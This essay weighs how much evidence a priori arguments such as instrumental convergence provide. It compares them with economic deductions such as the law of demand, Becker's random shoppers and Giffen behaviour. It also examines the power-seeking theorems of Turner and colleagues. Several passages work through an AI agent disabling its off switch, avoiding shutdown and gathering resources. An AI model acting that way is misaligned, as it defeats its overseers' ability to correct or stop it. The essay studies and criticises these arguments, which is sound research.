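# How much evidential weight a priori arguments like instrumental convergence deserve

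## What instrumental convergence claims, and how a deduction can count as evidence

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals would find many of the same means useful, such as staying in existence, gathering resources and gaining power. An agent is anything that chooses its actions for their expected effect on some goal, whether a person, a company or an AI system. Power means the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Many researchers who worry about advanced AI rely on this claim because it would let them predict some of an AI system's behavior without knowing its goal.

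The claim starts from the distinction between final goals, which people want for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which they want because they help with another goal. If a woman buys a plane ticket to Lisbon to see her sister, seeing her sister is a final goal and having the ticket is an instrumental one. The man in the next seat is flying out to sell software, and the student behind him is going to surf. Their final goals differ, but all three bought tickets, needed money to do it and had to be alive on the day. An observer at the gate could have guessed this without knowing why any of them was travelling. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work, also uses air travel to explain that people don't need a separate urge to buy tickets. They only need to want to get somewhere and know something about how airlines work.

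### The drives and the thesis

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show a common set of drives. They would model and improve their own workings, make their goals explicit and guard them against change, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. By "drives" he meant "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

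Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of that presentation, applied the argument to a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play once it is switched off, so it will act to stay on. More matter, energy and computing time would help it play, so it will try to get them, and it has no built-in reason to care whom it hurts in the process. He told the audience to expect "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". He thought the argument held whether engineers built the robot from neural networks or theorem provers, because he defined an intelligent system only as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal.

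In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) named the idea and gave it the wording that later writers mostly discuss. He defined an instrumental value as convergent if attaining it would raise an agent's chances of realizing its goal, for many different final goals and in many different situations. He inferred that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue such values. The step from "useful" to "pursued" is a further claim, which critics have challenged. Bostrom paired this with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. A highly intelligent machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, and it would still benefit from having energy and not being interrupted.

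Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner tug that willpower might resist. Most adults file a tax return because not filing would cause trouble that interferes with nearly everything else they want, but nobody says they have a drive to file. He discussed five convergent values and gave exceptions to each.

| Instrumental goal | Why it helps with most final goals | When it may not |
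|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | An agent that still exists later can go on working for its goal | Software that can copy itself may care little about any one copy |
| Keeping its final goals unchanged | A future self with the same goals will keep serving them | Changing a goal may make a promise credible to others, or save storage |
| Better reasoning and knowledge | Better decisions | The agent has reliable expert advice, or thinking costs too much |
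| Better technology | More output from the same inputs | The costs of developing and adopting it exceed the gain |
| More resources | Almost any project uses matter, energy and time | Rivals already hold them, or the agent cannot put them to cheap use |

The thesis is therefore a claim about most goals in ordinary circumstances, and it allows for exceptions by design. Arbital suggests an arbitrary threshold, calling a strategy convergent if the best available plan for at least 90 percent of simple, computable goals would include it. The entry also warns against the common mistake of showing only that a strategy is better than doing nothing, since another strategy may be better than both. Paying one seller $20,000 for a ticket to San Francisco would get a traveller there, but buying the ticket from another seller for $400 would be better. The thesis also doesn't predict what any particular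 laboratory will build, because its engineers might deliberately build one of the exceptions.

### Expected utility

To compare one plan with another, an agent needs some measure of how good each plan is. The usual measure comes from economics. A utility function assigns every possible outcome a number for how desirable it is to the agent. The expected utility of an action is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, and summed:

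EU(a) = P(o₁ | a) × U(o₁) + P(o₂ | a) × U(o₂) + …

Here *a* is an action, *o₁*, *o₂* and so on are its possible outcomes, P(o | a) is the probability of an outcome if the agent takes that action, and U(o) is the outcome's value. An agent maximizes expected utility if it always takes the action with the highest total.

Suppose the chess robot can play 100 games in a day and values each game at 1, but there is a 20 percent chance that its owner will switch it off halfway through. If it just plays, its expected utility is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 50, which is 90. If it first disables the switch, which takes as long as five games, it can play the remaining 95 undisturbed. It therefore disables the switch, even though the calculation assigns no value to staying alive. The result would be the same if the robot valued paperclips or digits of pi instead of chess games, and this is what convergence means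 here, that different goals lead to the same intermediate step.

But if disabling the switch took the time of fifteen games, the plan would be worth only 85 and the robot would leave the switch alone. Only a fact about the surroundings has changed, while the robot's goal and intelligence are the same. Auxiliary assumptions are premises of this kind, which a deduction needs in addition to its premise about the agent. A separate dispute is whether real AI systems would behave like expected-utility maximizers at all. Omohundro argued from the foundations of microeconomics that systems able to improve themselves would come to behave this way.

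### What "a priori" means here

Philosophers usually call knowledge a priori when it needs no support from experience, as with arithmetic. The arguments for instrumental convergence are a priori in a looser sense, because they derive a prediction from general premises about agents rather than from observations of the predicted behaviour. The premises themselves rely heavily on experience, which is how we know that machines need power to compute and that building things takes matter and energy. In 2008, nobody had an AI system on which to check the conclusion. According to Arbital in 2016, the abilities needed for the effect to appear were still well beyond the machine learning of the day.

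Economists had long reasoned this way. In an 1836 essay, reprinted in *Essays on Some Unsettled Questions of Political Economy*, John Stuart Mill argued that economics borrows laws of the human mind from psychology and works out what follows from them for the production and distribution of wealth. Growing corn, for example, depends on many laws of matter, which govern how seeds germinate, and on one law of mind. That law is a claim about an instrumental goal, since it holds that people desire subsistence and therefore will the means of getting it.

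Daniel Hausman's *Philosophy of Economics* uses tariffs to explain why looking at the economic facts isn't enough. We can compare countries with and without tariffs to see whether tariffs make countries richer, but those countries differ in many other ways, so the results are irregular. Mill therefore recommended learning the law of each cause in a setting where it acts almost alone, deducing what the causes will do together, and checking the result against what happens. Astronomers, for example, learned the law of gravity from the planets, whose motion hardly anything else affects. From that law and the positions of the sun and moon, they could deduce the tides and check the answer against the water level in the harbour. Mill called this the method a priori, although it begins and ends with observation.

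Forecasts of the tide in a harbour are mostly right but wrong in detail because, as Mill noted in *A System of Logic*, the shape of the sea bed, the nearness of the shores and the wind also affect the water. Gravity still pulls at the water on a windy day exactly as it does on a calm one. Mill called this a tendency, meaning the effect that a cause has when nothing else interferes, and that it keeps contributing when something does. Omohundro's definition of a drive, which includes the phrase "unless explicitly counteracted", describes a tendency in this sense.

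A true statement of a tendency can still be a poor guide to events. Mill observed that scientists of his day knew the laws of heat and evaporation on which rain depends, but could not predict rain because they could not observe enough of the circumstances. They could predict the tides better because they understood the largest causes. He believed that human behaviour in the mass resembles the tides, since what people have in common outweighs their differences. The deduction about chess robots cannot establish whether AI systems are more like the tides or the weather, because that depends on how strongly a goal affects a system's behaviour compared with everything else that shapes it, above all training.

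Mill's starting point also raises a difficulty, because it is hard to name a place where the pursuit of a goal acts almost alone. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, maintained that the same logic holds for anything that tries to accomplish something, including committees, companies, insect hives and bacteria. These do protect themselves and seek resources, but natural selection or bankruptcy removes those that fail to protect themselves, so they do not isolate the effect of pursuing a goal as neatly as the solar system isolates gravity.

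### Ricardo's forecast and the quarrel over testing

The economics that Mill was defending was largely David Ricardo's, and its best-known forecast shows how the method can go wrong. In 1817 Ricardo argued roughly that when wages rise above what workers need to live on, the working population grows. More people need more grain, so farmers plough worse land or work the good land harder, and each extra bushel takes more labour. Owners of good land can then charge more rent. Workers still have to eat, so wages cannot stay below subsistence for long, and profits fall instead. In the end profits are too low for anyone to invest, wages are back at subsistence, growth has stopped and only the landlords are well off.

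Rent did not take the growing share of national income that the theory predicted. According to Hausman, the data available to economists never matched the predicted trends after the book came out, yet the theory remained dominant for more than half a century. Its supporters attributed the failed predictions to "disturbing causes".

Such an excuse can be good. Someone who blames the wind for an error in a tide table can measure the wind and predict what next week's gale will do to the tide. The excuse is much weaker if economists name the disturbing cause only after each miss. Mill's method made this easy because he gave the final check so little weight, on the grounds that one odd tide is no reason to doubt the law of gravity. That is reasonable for gravity, which astronomers had tested severely elsewhere, but Ricardo's argument had weaker steps. It assumed that workers would respond to higher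 wages by having larger families, and that neither better farming nor imported grain would make up for the poorer soil. These assumptions could all be false even if landlords and employers do seek gain.

Economists later argued over whether such theories need testing at all. Ludwig von Mises, of the Austrian school, took the most extreme view. He held that the theorems of economics follow solely from the fact that people act purposefully, and that experience cannot refute them, just as it cannot refute a proof in geometry. Lionel Robbins, writing in the 1930s, was closer to Mill. He thought the basic postulates, such as that people can rank the things they want, were so familiar from daily life that nobody needed an experiment to establish them.

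Terence Hutchison objected in 1938 that economists had hedged their propositions with so many "other things being equal" clauses that no observation could count against them. He was also skeptical of claims about tendencies unless the predicted outcomes regularly occurred. Milton Friedman argued in a 1953 essay that economists should judge a theory only by how well it predicts, not by whether its assumptions are realistic. Hausman thinks Friedman was mistaken because, as Mill had already argued, too many causes affect market data for the data to test a theory properly.

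By Friedman's standard, the chess robot argument had no evidential weight in 2008, because nobody could yet compare its predictions with the behaviour of a capable machine. By Robbins's standard it had far more, provided that its premises about artificial agents are as familiar as his premises about shoppers, which is doubtful.

### Why a deduction can change a belief

An argument can be evidence for people even without new observations, because people don't see every consequence of what they already accept. In a chess problem, the rules and the position settle whether White can force mate in four moves, but the solver doesn't know the answer until she works it out. When she does, she is right to change her mind, even though no piece has moved. In the standard theory of probability, such an argument can't be evidence, because the theory describes an ideal reasoner who already sees every consequence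 of what it accepts and so learns nothing from a proof.

The same thing happens with beliefs about behaviour. Hausman gives the example of an extremely high minimum wage. There are no data on its effects, but most people know that firms can often choose between methods that use more or less labour, and that firms try to keep costs down. Together, these beliefs give good reason to expect that such a wage would raise unemployment, and someone who combines them for the first time learns something. Deductions of this sort are most useful where there are no observations, but without observations nobody can correct them.

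Omohundro found that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble following the argument about the chess robot and explaining it to friends. He also recalled some adults in his audiences standing up, red in the face, to shout that "economics doesn't describe intelligence". Their objection is legitimate. A valid deduction shows only that its premises cannot all be true if its conclusion is false, so a listener who finds the conclusion hard to believe may reject a premise instead. These listeners rejected the premise that an intelligent machine will act like the agents in economic theory, which is the premise the argument depends on most.

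A deduction's strength as evidence depends on how sure a person can be that all its premises, including auxiliary assumptions, are true together, and on how much of the conclusion that person had already taken into account. Hearing the same deduction again therefore adds no evidence. Ten papers that derive the same conclusion from the same assumption about agents are much weaker evidence than ten independent observations, because all ten arguments fail if the assumption is false.

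Ricardo's followers were confident of their premises, but for fifty years the economy contradicted their predictions and they kept explaining the discrepancy. Other economic deductions have held up well. Given that record, and how AI systems have behaved since researchers became able to test them, how much should the argument for instrumental convergence raise a reasonable person's probability that capable AI systems will seek survival, resources and power?

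## The law of demand, which holds even for random shoppers

The law of demand holds that people buy less of a good when its price goes up and nothing else changes. Economists have confirmed it in many kinds of market. They usually derive it from the premise that a shopper picks the combination of goods she likes best among those she can afford. In 1962 the economist Gary Becker derived it without that premise. If he was right, the law's long record of success is poor evidence that people behave like the agents in economic theory.

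### A shopper who maximizes utility

Suppose a shopper spends $100 a month on apples and bread, and bread costs $1 a loaf. Her utility is the number of kilos of apples multiplied by the number of loaves, so she wants some of each. When apples cost $2 a kilo, buying x kilos leaves her money for 100 − 2x loaves, so her utility is x(100 − 2x), which is largest at 25 kilos. When the price doubles to $4, her utility is x(100 − 4x), which is largest at 12.5 kilos, so she buys half as much.

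Those figures depend on the utility function, but a more general argument assumes only that her choices are consistent. Suppose that when apples go up to $4, someone gives her an extra $50, which is just enough to keep buying her usual 25 kilos and 50 loaves. She could now buy 30 kilos and 30 loaves instead, but that combination cost only $90 at the old prices, so she could already afford it and chose something else. She could also buy 20 kilos and 70 loaves, which would have cost $110 at the old prices, more than she could spend. So if she changes her purchases at all, she will buy fewer apples.

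The same holds for any numbers. Let the price rise from p to p′, and let her receive enough money to go on buying x kilos. A combination that uses up her new budget and includes x′ kilos would have cost her, at the old prices,

old income − (p′ − p)(x′ − x)

which is less than her old income whenever x′ is greater than x. So she has already turned down every combination with more apples.

If she then has to give back the $50, she is poorer. Most people buy less of most goods when they are poorer, and economists call such goods normal. For normal goods, the law of demand follows from consistent choice alone, but for other goods the loss of income works against it.

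### Shoppers who choose at random

*Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory* (Becker, 1962) replaced this careful shopper with one who chooses at random, with equal probability, among all the combinations that use up her budget. With apples at $2, she might buy anything from none to 50 kilos, so over many months she averages 25. With apples at $4, she can buy at most 25 kilos and averages 12.5. For an income I and a price p, the average is I/(2p). On average, she responds to the price exactly as the maximizer did, even though she has no preferences.

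Peck (2004), in *Teaching the Law of Downward Sloping Demand and Irrational Behavior*, simulated such shoppers on a spreadsheet, with an income of 100 and a second good priced at 1. He compared their choosing to throwing darts at the budget line.

| Price of the good | Bought by the maximizer | Expected average of random shoppers | Average in Peck's simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 42.6 |
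| 2 | 25 | 25 | 22.7 |
| 4 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 14.5 |

Individual shoppers followed the law much less consistently than the averages did. Of the fourteen whose purchases Peck listed, four bought less when the price fell from 2 to 1 and another four bought more when it rose from 2 to 4, so more than half broke the law at least once.

Random shoppers also pass the stricter test in which they receive money to make up for the higher price. With $150 to spend and apples at $4, they can buy at most 37.5 kilos and average 18.75, which is still below 25. But this result depends on having enough shoppers. When Peck simulated compensated price increases from 2 to 4, average purchases rose with ten shoppers and fell with fifty.

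Becker's other irrational shopper buys whatever she bought last time. *The economic consequences of homo economicus* (Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer 2013) explains why a population of such shoppers also obeys the law of demand. Take two of them after the price of apples has risen to $4 a kilo and each has received the extra $50. One used to buy 10 kilos of apples and 80 loaves, which now costs $120, so she can buy the same again. The other used to buy 40 kilos and 20 loaves, which now costs $180, more than she has, so she must cut back. Average purchases of apples fall because only the heavy buyers have to change what they buy.

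Choosing every combination with equal probability is a very special kind of randomness, but the result doesn't depend on it. Peck (2006), in *A Quick Look at Becker's Irrational Consumer*, gave a short proof. Let each shopper spend some random share of her income on apples, drawn from any distribution at all, and call the average share s. Average purchases are then

s × I / p

which falls as p rises. If shoppers spend 30 percent of their income on apples on average, they buy 15 kilos at $2 and 7.5 kilos at $4. Their average purchases match those of a utility maximizer who always spends 30 percent of her money on apples.

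The proof requires s to stay the same when the price changes. Suppose shoppers took a high price as a sign of quality and raised their average share from 30 to 70 percent when apples went from $2 to $4. They would then buy 17.5 kilos instead of 15, and the law would fail. So Becker still relied on psychology, but he replaced a strong premise about how people decide with a much weaker one, that on average they don't spend a larger share of their budget on a good when its price rises.

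*Law of demand and stochastic choice* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2021) later showed that other weak premises are also enough. It considers shoppers whose choices are partly random but follow two rules. The odds of choosing one combination of goods over another do not depend on what else is available, and nobody picks a combination when she could have had more of everything. On average, these shoppers buy less of a normal good when its price rises. The perfect maximizer and a shopper much like Becker's are both special cases.

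### Where the prices come from

Israel Kirzner, a student of Mises, objected within months that Becker had not got rid of rationality. Becker's shoppers respond to a price that somebody else has changed. *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction* (Langlois 2009) summarizes the objection: firms presumably set those prices, by noticing what is happening in the market and responding sensibly. According to Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer, Kirzner himself explained prices by saying that people whose plans have failed make better ones, which random or inert shoppers cannot do. The editors of Kirzner's *The Economic Point of View* (1960), who reprinted the exchange in a later edition, add that he thought Becker had tacitly given his shoppers objectives.

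Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer point out that Becker's short 1963 reply did not address where prices come from. His original article did contain a theory of firms. A firm cannot lose money forever, and at a higher price it can cover its costs at more levels of output. Firms that choose at random among those levels will therefore produce more on average when the price is higher. This explains how much firms offer at a given price, but not who changes the price when there are too many apples.

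Three decades later, Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder ran a market in which the traders were computer programs that submitted random bids and offers (*Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, 1993). They used a double auction, where buyers call out bids, sellers call out offers, and a trade happens when a bid and an offer meet. Vernon Smith had shown in the 1960s that people trading for money in such auctions soon reach roughly the prices that economic theory predicts. Gode and Sunder measured efficiency, the share of the possible gains from trade that the traders achieve.

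Efficiency came close to 100 percent when the programs were barred from buying a unit for more than it was worth to them or selling one for less than it had cost them. Without this restriction, they did much worse. For example, if a seller with a cost of $12 sells to a buyer who values the unit at $5, the trade destroys $7 of value, whatever the price. The restriction prevents that trade, because no price is both at least $12 and at most $5. With the restriction, prices also moved towards the theoretical level over a few rounds, much as they had with human traders.

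This answers part of Kirzner's objection, since prices can settle without anyone planning them. But a replication, *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior*, found that the result depends crucially on a detail of the auction's rules that had escaped notice. The restriction is also stricter than an ordinary spending limit. Gode and Sunder's software stopped buyers from paying $10 for something they valued at $5, whereas a shopper's bank only stops her from spending money she doesn't have.

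Becker wrote that "households may be irrational and yet markets quite rational". The obituary *Gary Becker, RIP* (2014) warns against reading too much into this line. Random shoppers still produce a downward-sloping market demand curve, but they go home with baskets they would gladly swap. The usual argument that markets leave people as well off as possible therefore doesn't apply, because it assumes that shoppers choose what they like best.

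### Telling maximizers from random shoppers

Economists often defend the assumption that shoppers maximize utility by saying that people choose as if they did, even though nobody does the calculation. Milton Friedman's view that a theory should be judged by its predictions supports this defence. But assuming that shoppers choose at random leads to the same prediction about market demand, so the prediction's success can't be evidence for one account over the other. To tell the two accounts apart, an experimenter has to track individual shoppers' choices.

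Moscati and Tubaro (2009), in *Random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory*, examined experiments that tested the two accounts against each other as explanations of what consumers buy. The later version, *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory*, covers six of these experiments. It concludes that the as-if defence is "weak" in several ways and has harmed the design of the experiments.

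Such tests are harder than they look, because random choices are often consistent by luck. A random shopper given the two budgets from earlier, $100 with apples at $2 and $150 with apples at $4, contradicts herself only if she buys fewer than 25 kilos under the first and more than 25 under the second. The chance of that is 1/2 × 1/3, or one in six, so she passes for a maximizer five times out of six.

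### When demand rises with the price

A price rise does two things to a shopper. It makes the good dearer compared with other goods, which economists call the substitution effect, and it makes her poorer, which they call the income effect. For a consistent chooser, the substitution effect never increases purchases. The income effect can, if the good is one that people buy more of when they are poor. The Slutsky equation, named after the economist Eugen Slutsky, puts the two together:

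ε = εˢ − b × εʷ

Here ε is the percentage change in purchases when the price rises by 1 percent, and εˢ is the part of that change due to substitution, which is zero or negative. b is the share of the budget spent on the good, and εʷ is the percentage change in purchases when the shopper becomes 1 percent richer. If εˢ is −0.2, b is 0.5 and εʷ is −1, then ε is −0.2 − 0.5 × (−1) = +0.3, so people buy more of the good when its price rises.

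Alfred Marshall described such a case in 1895 and credited it to Robert Giffen. When the price of bread rose, poor families who could no longer afford both bread and meat would give up meat and eat more bread, which was still the cheapest food. Economists taught this as Giffen behaviour for a century without a good example, though George Stigler joked that an economist who found a real failure of the law would be "assured of immortality, professionally speaking". Textbooks usually cited potatoes in the Irish famine, but their price rose because blight had destroyed the crop, so the Irish as a whole can hardly have eaten more of them.

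Jensen and Miller (2008), in *Giffen Behavior and Subsistence Consumption*, looked for Giffen behaviour among the urban poor of two Chinese provinces, where most people lived mainly on one staple food. In Hunan, a yuan bought about 1,400 calories of rice or 330 calories of pork. Someone there who had 2 yuan a day for food, needed 2,000 calories and otherwise wanted as much pork as possible would spend about 1.25 yuan on rice and the rest on pork. If rice became a quarter more expensive, the same spending would no longer buy her 2,000 calories. She would have to move about 0.45 yuan from pork to rice, and would end up eating some 8 percent more rice than before. Once rice cost over 40 percent more than it did at first, she couldn't reach 2,000 calories even by spending everything on it, so any further rise would make her eat less rice. Jensen and Miller therefore predicted Giffen behaviour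 only among people who were poor but not too poor.

The experiment included 1,300 households, half in Hunan and half in Gansu, where the staple is wheat. For five months in 2006, randomly chosen households received vouchers worth 0.10, 0.20 or 0.30 yuan off each 500 grams of rice in Hunan, or of wheat flour in Gansu. Rice cost about 1.2 yuan per 500 grams and flour about 1.04, so these discounts were large. The other households received no vouchers. Every member of each household reported what they had eaten the previous day, once before the subsidy, once during it and once after it.

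Across all the Hunan households, a 1 percent rise in the price of rice went with a 0.22 percent rise in rice eaten, which could have been chance. Jensen and Miller then looked separately at households that got less than 80 percent of their calories from rice, and so had other food to cut. In that group the increase was 0.45 percent, statistically significant at the 1 percent level. Among households getting between 60 and 80 percent of their calories from rice, it was 0.64 percent. The poorest households, which ate almost nothing but rice, ate much less of it when the price rose. Households that ate a fair amount of meat ate 1.13 percent less of it for each 1 percent rise in the price of rice, as the theory predicts.

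The Gansu results are weaker. Over the whole sample, demand fell as the price rose, and it clearly increased with price only in certain subgroups, such as households that ate at least 50 grams of meat per person a day. Jensen and Miller attributed this to the local diet. Most families in Gansu ate hardly any meat they could give up, and they could switch between home-made bread and shop-bought noodles, which the vouchers did not cover. This explanation is plausible, but they thought of it after seeing the data, and they acknowledged the danger of searching through many subgroups for a result. The Hunan finding held when they moved the 80 percent cut-off anywhere between 70 and 90 percent.

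Random shoppers with stable habits would not have behaved like this. Jensen and Miller could predict that the moderately poor would eat more rice while the very poorest ate less only because they knew what these families were trying to achieve. The exception to the law of demand is therefore better evidence than the law itself that people pursue goals.

The law of demand follows mostly from people's budgets. The essay *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018) argues that budgets are facts about the institutions of capitalism, not about how people think, so other institutions would produce a different economics. An economist can predict that apple sales will fall when the price rises without knowing what anyone wants, because the higher price leaves everyone with fewer options. Omohundro's chess robot faces no comparable constraint. If it picked its actions at random, it would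 have no particular tendency to disable its off switch, so the prediction that it would disable the switch depends on the robot actually pursuing its goal.

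## Theorems that most goals favour keeping options open

Omohundro argued informally that nearly any goal would lead a machine to protect itself. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved a version of this claim for ideal agents in simple worlds. In the situations it describes, staying switched on and keeping options open is best for most goals. The strength of this result as evidence about real AI systems depends largely on what "most" means.

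### States, rewards and power

The theorems are about Markov decision processes, which are models where an agent's actions move the world between a finite number of states. What happens next depends only on the current state and the action. Each state has a reward, a number for how good it is to be there, and the full list of rewards serves as the agent's final goal. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every state, and an optimal policy earns the most reward over time.

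An agent with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 gives later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward t steps away by γᵗ. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 three steps away is worth 7.29 now.

Suppose an agent can either switch itself off permanently or walk into a corridor that leads to three rooms, A, B and C, and must stay in whichever room it enters. Let Off give a reward of 3 at every step, the corridor 0 and the best room 4. The corridor leads to a better state but takes one step longer, so it is worth taking only if the discount factor γ is above 0.75 (4γ > 3). A very patient agent, with γ close to 1, cares only about where it will end up.

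Turner and colleagues define the power of a state by how well an agent could do from there, on average, across many possible goals:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V\*(s, γ) is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy earns starting from state s. R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the formula subtracts because the agent is already there and can't change it. E is the average over possible lists of rewards. The factor (1 − γ)/γ converts the total into a reward per step, since the total would otherwise grow without limit as γ approached 1.

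If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent in Off can get only one reward, which averages 1/2, so Off has a power of 1/2. An agent in the corridor can choose the best of three rewards, which averages 3/4, so the corridor has a power of 3/4. Power in this sense does not involve control over people.

### What "most goals" means

These averages depend on which goals are included. If every goal ranked Off first, Off would have the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore take any list of rewards and count the ways of assigning them to states. The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can go to Off and the three rooms in 24 orders. Off gets the 4 in 6 of them, so for a very patient agent, switching off is best in those 6 and the corridor is best in the other 18.

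The proof doesn't require listing the orders. In any order where Off is best, swapping the rewards of Off and room A gives room A the highest reward, which makes the corridor best. Different orders stay different after the swap, so at least as many orders favour the corridor as favour Off. The same reasoning works for any list of rewards, and for much larger worlds, as long as one region contains a relabelled copy of everything the agent could do in the other. "Most" here means at least half. The true share in the corridor example is three quarters, but this proof doesn't establish that.

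The paper shows that for agents that care only about their average reward over unlimited time, most goals make it best not to stay forever in any one particular state, provided there are others to stay in. A robot can pause in the middle of a room and then move on, but it can't leave the off state, so most goals make it best to avoid shutdown altogether. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, a player who walks into a ghost gets a single "game over" screen, while a player who turns away can still reach thousands of other endings.

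The action that leads to more power is not always the best one. In an example from the paper's appendix, one road leads to three end states, and a second road leads more directly to two of the same three. The first road has a power of 3/4 and the second 2/3. But the first is the better choice only if the third end state is the best, which happens one time in three. An early account of the theory was wrong about how power relates to optimal action. *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* acknowledged the mistake after the researchers Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy pointed it out.

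### Agents that fall short of the optimum

Nobody can compute an optimal policy for a complicated world, so it matters whether the result also holds for decision-makers that aren't optimal. Turner and Tadepalli showed that it often does in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). In their main example, Pac-Man can die at once or escape and end up with either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes.

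| How the agent chooses | Orders in which survival is likelier | Orders in which death is likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the best outcome | 4 | 2 |
| Takes the worst outcome | 4 | 2 |
| Usually takes a better outcome, with some randomness | 4 | 2 |
| Picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 2 (the other 4 are even) | 0 |
| Picks any outcome at random | 6 | 0 |
| Always goes to the ghost | 0 | 6 |

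Turner and Tadepalli call all but the last of these agents retargetable, which means roughly that whenever such an agent would choose death, swapping some of the values would make it choose survival. They also proved a stronger result that the earlier paper had left open. If the larger set of outcomes contains n separate copies of the smaller one, at least n times as many orders favour the larger set. In the corridor example n is 3, and exactly three times as many orders favour the larger set, 18 to 6.

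An agent that seeks the worst outcome survives as often as one that seeks the best, because two of the three outcomes involve survival. This resembles Becker's finding that random shoppers obey the law of demand, with two differences. The random agent in the table picks a destination at random and then gets there, which, as Turner and Tadepalli note, is quite unlike turning a steering wheel at random. More importantly, Becker's result holds for almost any spread of stable habits because budgets constrain every shopper, whereas nothing stops the agent in the corridor example from switching off. If training produced a thousand agents and 950 of them ranked Off first, those 950 would switch off, and the count of 18 to 6 would still be correct. The prediction therefore depends on how training selects goals.

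Whether a training method is retargetable depends partly on how good it is. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an old video game in which the player collects treasure from many rooms, an early learning system called DQN never got out of the first room, so changing the rewards could not send it anywhere else. A better method can find a sword several rooms away as well as the key in the first room, so swapping the rewards for the two changes where it goes. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that training methods will become more retargetable as they improve, and that the tendency to seek power will then appear. If they are right, a lack of power-seeking would count against the theory only in strong systems.

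### Goals that training leaves open

In these theorems, the list of rewards is the agent's goal. In real training, rewards change how a network behaves, and the network may not end up pursuing reward. Developers also choose rewards to encourage behaviour they like, so counting every possible order of the rewards seems irrelevant. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to address this by counting only the goals that fit an agent's training.

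The training-compatible goals are all the lists of rewards under which every action the agent took in training was the best available. There can be several. In the video game *CoinRun*, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so an agent whose goal was to get the coin would have behaved the same as one whose goal was to reach the end. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent still ran to the end instead of going to the coin.

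Suppose a trained agent reaches a state it never saw in training, cannot return to any state it did see, and can either shut down or carry on. Training places no limits on the rewards of the new states, so shuffling those rewards among the states produces another goal that fits the training equally well. If the agent is sufficiently patient and can keep returning to n new states, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown. With nine such states, that is at least 90 percent.

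Some of the assumptions favour carrying on over shutting down. In this model an agent collects the reward for shutdown only once, but it can collect other rewards repeatedly. With γ at 0.9, staying in a neighbouring state for ever is worth ten times that state's reward, so the shutdown reward must be at least ten times as large to match it. Krakovna and Kramar also rule out negative rewards. If they allowed them, shutting down would be the better option under some goals.

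The most important assumption is that training picks one of the compatible goals at random. The *CoinRun* agent is poor evidence for this. Under a randomly chosen goal, the values of states in the new levels would have been unrelated to anything in the old ones, so the agent would have had no reason to run to the end. It went wrong by following a simple rule that had worked before. Krakovna and Kramar list random selection among the assumptions they would like later work to relax or test.

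### Which worlds and which goals the proofs cover

The theorems require one region to contain an exact copy of the other, and a little randomness can break the match. If each door in the corridor leads to the wrong room 3 percent of the time, no choice there has a certain result. Switching off still does, so the corridor contains no exact copy of it and the theorem doesn't apply. Yet of the 24 ways to assign rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, switching off is still best in 6 and entering the corridor in 18. Turner and colleagues acknowledge the problem with irregular randomness and hope for later results about near copies. Critics have also complained that the theorem about single actions doesn't cover choices the agent can undo, and that few readers could work out from some twenty interlocking definitions what the paper had proved. These are real gaps, but near copies probably behave much like exact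 ones.

The choice of which goals to count matters more. In a world with a trillion states, developers reward features of the situation, such as points scored or dots eaten, rather than setting a reward for each state. Most ways of shuffling rewards among states would produce a reward function no one could specify. Turner later extended the theory to rewards based on features. Suppose a strategy game rewards an agent at the end according to the resources it holds, with a separate weight for each kind. If any weight is positive, a well-trained agent will gather that resource and has to survive to do so. If all the weights are negative, it will throw everything away and has no incentive to avoid losing. Developers who want a useful system will rarely choose only negative weights. This helps the argument, but it is a fact about developers that the theorem doesn't establish.

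Turner also found that the tendency disappears for goals that rank complete records of what the agent did and saw. Suppose the agent in the corridor picks its room by pressing one of three buttons. In the formal model, an agent in Off can still press the same three buttons, although nothing happens. Three records therefore begin with switching off and three begin with the corridor, so neither choice has an advantage. It would be strange to care which button one pressed after being switched off. But the agent and its surroundings are the same as before, and the majority for staying on has vanished only because the goals rank something different.

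### Dreamland and the old lady

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) raises three objections to using these theorems to argue that AI could permanently disempower humanity. The first is that Turner and colleagues proved a result about avoiding shutdown, while the argument needs agents that would take complete and permanent control from people. Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient agents would accumulate resources at others' expense, but they don't argue for this at length, and they acknowledge that they don't yet understand when seeking power in their sense disempowers anyone else. An agent might keep its options open to save the whales. It might even lose options by disempowering people, since it would have fewer agents to deal with.

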